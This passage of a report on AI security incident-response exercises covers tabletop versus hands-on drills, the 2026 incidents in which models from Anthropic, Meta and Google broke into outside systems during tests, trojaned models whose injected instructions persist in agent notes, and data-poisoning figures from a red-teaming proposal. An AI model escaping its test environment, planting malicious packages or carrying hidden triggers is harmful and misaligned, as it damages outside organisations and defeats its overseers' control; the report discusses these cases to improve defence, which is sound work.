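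The inquiry recommends that each government publish an exercise's findings within three months and a plan with specific steps within six. It also recommends one online archive of exercise reports, open to everyone involved in emergency planning, which would make it harder to withhold lessons from the people who need them. A company could adopt similar rules, but if it changes its AI systems every few weeks, six months may be too long because it may have replaced the system the exercise covered by then.

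A deadline also lets the company count the problems fixed on time, which is a better measure than the number of satisfied participants. If the furniture company's exercise reveals six problems and staff fix four within three months, the company has evidence of changed behaviour. Managers could inflate this figure by recording only the easy problems, so someone outside the team should check the list against the observers' notes.

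### Why talk can overstate readiness

In a discussion, people describe what the plan tells them to do without having to do it, so problems can stay hidden. Suppose the furniture company's developer says he would restore last month's version of the agent within an hour, and everyone accepts this. If he had to do it, he might discover that nobody had kept the old version, or that it no longer worked with the new order tool. Winchester Accord revealed the fire service's delay because firefighters had to turn up. In a discussion, a fire officer could have said that the crews were on their way. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which practice under pressure exposed errors that discussions had missed.

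Facilitators also spare participants from having to detect the attack. In the June 2024 scenario, the players learned that the retrained spam filter was letting attacks through, but in a real company somebody would have to notice. At nine extra phishing emails a day, as in the earlier example, a company that takes 20 days to notice will receive 180 before it responds. An exercise that starts on the twentieth day might correctly show that staff can restore the old filter within an hour, but it would leave out the period in which most of the harm occurs.

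People who write exercise scenarios tend to choose problems with a known solution. Edzén, whose work Vykopal and colleagues include in their 2024 review, suggests that participants bring unsolved problems of their own instead. Anwar and Liu add that participants often have to play several roles at once. If the security engineer also plays the lawyer, for example, the group won't learn how long the real lawyer needs to approve a warning to customers.

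Organisers can correct for much of this without holding a full operational exercise. They can ask the developer to open the folder where the old version should be, or give the players a week of ordinary logs and see whether anyone spots the attack. The 2024 review similarly suggests having trainees carry out simulated actions while instructors watch whether they do what the situation requires.

A relaxed discussion is useful for teaching because people can admit that they don't know something and a facilitator can stop to explain it. Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one main aim for each exercise, because the aim affects everything from the scenario to how much the facilitators help. Facilitators should help a group that gets stuck if the aim is to teach, but mostly keep quiet if the aim is to find out how well the group would manage alone. Most of the exercises in the studies Chambers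 and colleagues reviewed had several aims, so a good performance may partly reflect the facilitators' help.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a company treats its exercise as a test that a team can pass or fail. In this invented example, teams that are ready for a real incident pass 90% of the time, and teams that are not ready pass 60% of the time, because describing a response is easier than carrying it out. Before the exercise, the managers think their team is as likely to be ready as not. Among 100 such teams, 45 of the 50 ready teams and 30 of the 50 unready teams would pass, so a pass should raise the managers' estimate that their team is ready from 50% to 60%.

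| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not ready | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 teams that pass, 45 are ready, so a pass raises the chance that the managers' team is ready from 50% to 60%. Of the 25 that fail, 20 are not ready, so a failure raises the chance that the team is unready from 50% to 80%. A failure is more informative than a pass because ready teams seldom fail but unready teams often pass.

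The same calculation works for any starting point if the managers use odds:

odds of being ready after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if ready / chance of this result if not ready)

A pass multiplies the odds that a team is ready by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the managers had initially thought that only one team in five was ready, a pass would raise their estimate of the team's chance of being ready from 20% to just 27%.

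If the results of two exercises of the same kind were independent, passing both would raise the chance that a team is ready from 50% to 69%. The actual increase is smaller, because an unready team that passed the first exercise by talking well will probably pass the second the same way.

Making the exercise harder for teams that aren't ready would help more. Suppose the team has to restore the old version of the agent instead of describing how, and now 80% of ready teams pass but only 20% of unready ones do. A pass then raises the chance that the team is ready from 50% to 80%. But a fifth of the ready teams fail, so managers should look into why a team failed before they blame anyone.

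Nobody knows the true pass rates for any exercise on AI security. To measure them, researchers would need a separate way to tell which teams were ready. They would have to follow teams into real incidents, which the studies did not do. The calculation also treats readiness as a single quality, but a team can be ready for a poisoned spam filter and unprepared for an incident that no exercise covered.

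### The incidents of 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate case, which is not one of the four.

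Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its own model had done the same, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

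CISA's scenario of June 2024 rested on different assumptions.

| | Scenario of June 2024 | Incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | Outsiders poison a dataset and publish a malicious model | A company or its partners test an AI model |
| What the AI system does | It fails to stop attacks, or brings harm into the company | It breaks into other systems |
| Whose systems are at risk | Those of the company using the AI | Those of outside organisations |
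| What people wrongly trust | Public data and downloads | The separation between the test and the internet |
| Who needs a warning | Agencies and other possible victims | The organisations that the model entered |

A team that had practised the 2024 scenario would have learned to look for an outside attacker. The 2026 incidents involved no outside attacker, and investigators needed records of the developer's own tests. The uploaded package was the closest match to the scenario, because anyone who downloaded it would have seen something much like the malicious copy of a model that staff download in the script. The exercise would therefore have helped possible victims more than the people running the test.

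A better scenario would not necessarily have prevented the incidents, because people can discuss a test environment for hours without discovering that someone has left it connected to the internet. The organisers' choice of a supply-chain attack was also reasonable, since such attacks remain a realistic threat. But even a perfect performance in the June 2024 exercise would have provided little evidence of whether a company could contain a model under test, or how quickly it would notice a containment failure.

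A tabletop scenario could begin with an email from a stranger who says that someone at the company has broken into her server. The players would have to find out which tests were running and who could stop them, and decide what to tell her before they knew whether she was right. They would also need to ask which authorities to inform, and their lawyer might not have a clear answer. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments. But some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, from October 2026.

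## How do these methods fit with technical tests and formal requirements?

A company can use a design review to identify a risk and a scenario exercise to find out whether anyone has the authority to deal with it. It can then run a technical test to check whether the control works, and repeat the test to check whether the repair has held.

### Following one risk through

Suppose the furniture company has stopped renting a model for its order agent and instead downloads one, runs it on its own computers and updates it every month. It also lets the agent keep notes about customers. The results below are invented.

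1. **Design review.** The analysts notice that an outsider could tamper with the monthly download. A compromised model might behave normally until an email contains a certain phrase, then redirect orders (`model:2:Trojan` in the BIML-78). The analysts propose a control, which is to switch off the agent and restore the last trusted version. They also set targets that someone can check: 30 minutes to stop the agent and four hours to restore it.
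2. **Scenario exercise.** Managers talk through an attack on a Saturday. They discover that nobody on duty at weekends may switch off the agent, and that nobody has decided which old version counts as trusted. They give the weekend supervisor that authority and make the developer responsible for labelling old versions, each with a deadline.
3. **Technical test.** The security engineer sets up a copy of the system with fictitious customers and installs a harmless altered model that redirects their orders. The staff switch it off and restore the old version, but the next test order still goes to the wrong address. The altered model had written an instruction into the agent's notes, and the old model obeys it.
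4. **Repair.** The company changes its procedure so that staff also rebuild the notes from the order records. The analysts add the notes to their diagram as a place where an attack can survive.
5. **Repeat.** Two months later, different employees face the same kind of attack with a new phrase. This time the restored agent handles the test orders correctly.

The managers would probably have missed the problem with the notes if they had only talked, because restoring an old version sounds like a complete fix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that replacing a model may not end an incident, because the attacker's changes can survive in an agent's memory, search index, plugins or startup instructions. It recommends cutting off the agent's access first, even before anyone knows where the problem is. Staff should then rebuild each of these parts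 from a protected source and stop other machines from copying the contaminated material back.

The company can also keep the failed test order and run it again before every update. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends turning incidents into repeatable tests.

### What to measure

The technical tests give the company three times to compare.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | First test | Repeat |
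|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The agent redirects the first order | Someone recognises the problem | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to stop | Someone recognises the problem | The agent can no longer change orders | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Time to restore | The agent can no longer change orders | A trusted version handles test orders correctly | 7 hours | 3 hours |

If the altered model redirects four orders an hour, the damage depends on the first two times:

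redirected orders = 4 × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

That gives 40 orders in the first test and 10 in the repeat. Halving only the time to stop would have reduced the 40 to 38, while halving only the time to detect would have reduced it to 22. The company should therefore try to detect attacks faster before it tries to speed up the shutdown. The time to restore doesn't affect the number of redirected orders, but it determines how long staff must process orders by hand.

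The time to detect is meaningful only if the staff don't know that a test is under way. Speed can also be the wrong goal. Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI company's internal agent, counts a shutdown as unsafe if it comes too late, but also if nothing is wrong or if it lasts too long. The company should therefore count false alarms as well.

A fourth measure covers the repairs:

share closed on time = actions checked and closed by their original deadline / all actions whose original deadline has passed

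Suppose eight actions have reached their deadlines and the staff closed six of them on time, or 75%. If managers postponed the other two and counted only the actions now due, the share would rise to 100% without any further work. The formula uses original deadlines to prevent this. It also requires a check that the work was done, because the developer could otherwise close his action by writing an instruction about labelling old versions without labelling any.

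*AI Sandbox* (2026) describes a shared AI platform with targets of this kind. Its operators aim to fix critical weaknesses within seven days and serious ones within 30, review every incident within ten working days, and hold tabletop exercises twice a year. Other organisations can use these figures as a starting point, though they are targets rather than results.

### What red teams and operational exercises add

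The furniture company's engineer knew the recovery plan and chose an attack to suit it. A red team chooses its own way in, so it can reach parts of the system that the analysts overlooked. An operational exercise also tests the defenders, because staff have to respond with their real tools.

The US Department of Defense combined the two in June 1997 in the exercise Eligible Receiver 97. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers. Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team used off-the-shelf equipment and commonly available tools, yet broke into military networks and seriously degraded the systems commanders relied on. One of the team's leaders said the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it could have. Sobczak (2015) reports in *A cyber wake-up call rings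 on after 18 years* that most participants had no advance notice.

During the exercise, officers also found it hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, so it was unclear whether the police or the military should respond. A discussion might have raised that question too, but it could not have shown how easily the red team would get in. In December 1998 the department created its first joint command for defending its networks, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command.

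Sobczak reports that the agency whose networks the red team attacked needed months to fully restore its systems, and that the NSA took until August to finish listing the weaknesses it had found there.

Organisers often restrain red teams to avoid this kind of disruption. Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, told Sobczak that if the attackers win too quickly, organisers may restart the exercise with tighter limits on the attackers so that everyone else can train. Lin considers this reasonable but points out that readers of the final report may not realise how much damage the attackers could have done. The report should therefore list what the organisers stopped the red team from doing.

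The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* slides listed "Validate solutions to Lessons Learned" among the next steps. Only months after the exercise, before the department had fixed everything, real intruders broke into military computers in an incident it called Solar Sunrise. A summary by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, since legal questions remained open and there was still no effective warning system. The same happened with Winchester Accord in Manchester, where an exercise found real weaknesses but a real attack tested them before the repairs were complete.

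### A proposal to red-team AI companies

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Eligible Receiver as the model for exercises that the US government would fund at leading AI companies. The exercises would test whether an attacker could secretly degrade a model or make it serve the attacker.

The organisers would split each exercise in two because few people are expert in both breaking into computer systems and corrupting models. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's training data, computers and development systems. Private specialists in machine-learning security would start with some level of access and try to corrupt a model. In the first rounds, these specialists would have full access and know the defences. The organisers would then remove these advantages one at a time to find out how strong the defences must be for the company to detect and block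 an attack.

Splitting the test between two teams makes it easier to find qualified teams, but it leaves the connection between the two halves untested. One team might show that it can reach the training data, and the other that it can corrupt a model if it has such access, but neither would have shown that an intruder could do both unnoticed. A design review that examines each component separately has the same weakness, so the organisers should run at least some attacks from start to finish.

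The exercises would also use separate computers and copies of the training system, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this would make the exercises less realistic, and they aren't confident that the exercises would still be realistic enough.

Their larger doubt is about pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. They consider poisoning training data the main way to attack a model's integrity, but they write of pretraining attacks, "we are uncertain how to red team such attacks". Later training may remove the planted behaviour, so a red team would have to follow the model through its whole development to know whether the attack had worked. If it had, the company might need to restart training.

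Their arithmetic shows why this gap matters. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the same number of documents would work on a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment, so it gives a reason to investigate the attack but does not estimate how often it would succeed.

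Banerjee and Aarne suggest a pilot with one or two volunteer companies, followed by two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from AI developers that have large federal contracts or that it designates as critical infrastructure. The detailed results would be secret, though participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. Secrecy keeps the results from attackers, but the British pandemic exercise of 2016 shows the danger of withholding lessons from people who need them. Those people would include companies that use the models, such as the furniture company.

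### What AI incident response still lacks

When a red team finds a corrupted model, the company still has to decide what to do about it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. It reports that existing procedures already cover some incidents, such as data leaks, but that tampering with models, model theft, malicious inputs and misaligned behaviour "lack clear detection, attribution, or remediation pathways". Staff may therefore not know how to notice such an incident, find out who caused it or repair the system.

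Gekker and colleagues propose exercises on these incidents, tools that detect a tampered model and restore a safe version, and standard playbooks that people test before adopting them widely. They also want organisations to decide in advance who may take disruptive action. The playbooks would differ by role. A company that uses a model might disable the affected application, while the model's developer might withdraw access, stop further training or retrain the model.

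The participants ranked specifications for red-teaming second and incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but did not place playbooks among the ten most important priorities. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and, as the paper discloses, could profit from these recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings still reflect expert opinion rather than a count of incidents that companies handled badly.

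Gekker and colleagues seem to disagree with ANSSI, which found that organisations' existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI. The practical difference is small, because ANSSI's participants also wanted ways to detect a change in a model's behaviour and replace the model, and Gekker and colleagues want to adapt existing procedures.

By May 2026, NIST had not settled whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) raised the question at a workshop that month, in *AI Incident Management*, and proposed two projects, one on attacks against AI systems and one on harm from misuse or malfunction. The second would concentrate on national security and public safety, so it might offer little help with an agent that changes the wrong furniture order. NIST's Alex Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which incidents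 would justify changes to the institute's general guide to incident response.

More specific advice followed in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They include preparing staff, checking that monitoring works, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The document concerns agents that take significant actions without instructions from their operator or an attacker, so it fits the break-ins during tests in 2026 much better than an order agent that obeys a malicious email. That month the agencies also urged developers to strengthen their test environments and recommended independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier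 AI systems* (2026).

Other NIST work was still in draft. A preliminary version of the Cyber AI Profile covers both securing AI and defending against attacks that use it. Its comment period ended in January 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a new draft of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, concentrates on agents and is open for comment until December 18.

### Duties and advice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, although it often says that companies "shall" do something. "Shall" marks what a company must do if it chooses to follow the code, and "should" marks a recommendation. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, contains nearly the same provisions. A standard doesn't bind a company by itself, but customers can write it into their contracts.

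| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats, including when a setting changes, and apply controls to the risks found | Review the analysis regularly and cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning |
| Incidents | Create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan | Support users and others affected by an incident |
| Recovery | Adapt disaster plans to attacks on AI systems | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |
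| Testing | Test the system before deploying it | Use independent security testers |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Watch for sudden or gradual changes in the system's behaviour |

A company that follows the code must act on its threat analysis, though it may take the cost of each control into account. The duty is weaker for exercises: the company must test its incident plan, but the code doesn't specify what counts as a test, how often to hold one or how soon to fix the problems, so a short discussion every few years might be enough. The code only recommends being able to restore a trusted version, although the furniture company's whole response depends on that ability.

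The EU's AI Act legally requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with simulated attacks, protect them against real ones, and report serious incidents. These companies can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary code of practice. None of these duties specifically requires a tabletop exercise, and none applies to a business that merely uses such a model, although that business may have other duties under the Act. ETSI notes that an organisation that changes an AI system can count as its provider under the Act, so the furniture company should check whether this would apply to it before it modifies the model it downloads.

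AI companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to rules for developing and releasing models. The companies write these rules themselves and can revise them. In September 2025, Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found that the frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

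### Do requirements produce paperwork?

Critics of formal requirements can argue that companies will produce whatever inspectors check. A company could fill in a template for its threat model, hold the same easy exercise every year and file the attendance list, while the people who should be repairing the shutdown procedure spend their time on forms. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, also warns against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability" and against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The slides give no examples, and the forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but the distinction is sound because a company can report an incident promptly and still be unable to stop it.

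One reply is that purely voluntary advice has the least effect on the companies that care least about security. Responding to an attack also requires some paperwork. The furniture company can't choose a trusted version unless someone has recorded where each version came from and when the company installed it. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests making a threat model a condition of approval for deployment, which gives reviewers a chance to object before customers depend on the system. For small organisations, it recommends reusable templates instead of a formal review. Templates save money, but the furniture company won't learn from one that an attack can persist through its agent's notes.

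A better approach is for a regulator or customer to ask for different evidence: the log of a timed restoration, the list of actions past their original deadlines, and a retest of everything that failed. Companies could manipulate this evidence too, for example by testing their simplest system on a quiet day, so someone from outside the company should choose the system and the date. For a small company, restoring one agent on a spare computer might take a day, far less than a full red-team exercise.

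Such a rule would also distinguish between holding an exercise and acting on its results. Manchester's emergency services held Winchester Accord in 2016, so they would have met a duty to hold an exercise that year. A duty to repeat, within six months, the parts that had gone wrong would have required them to check, well before the Arena attack, whether firefighters could arrive on time and whether the officer in charge could keep up with the work.
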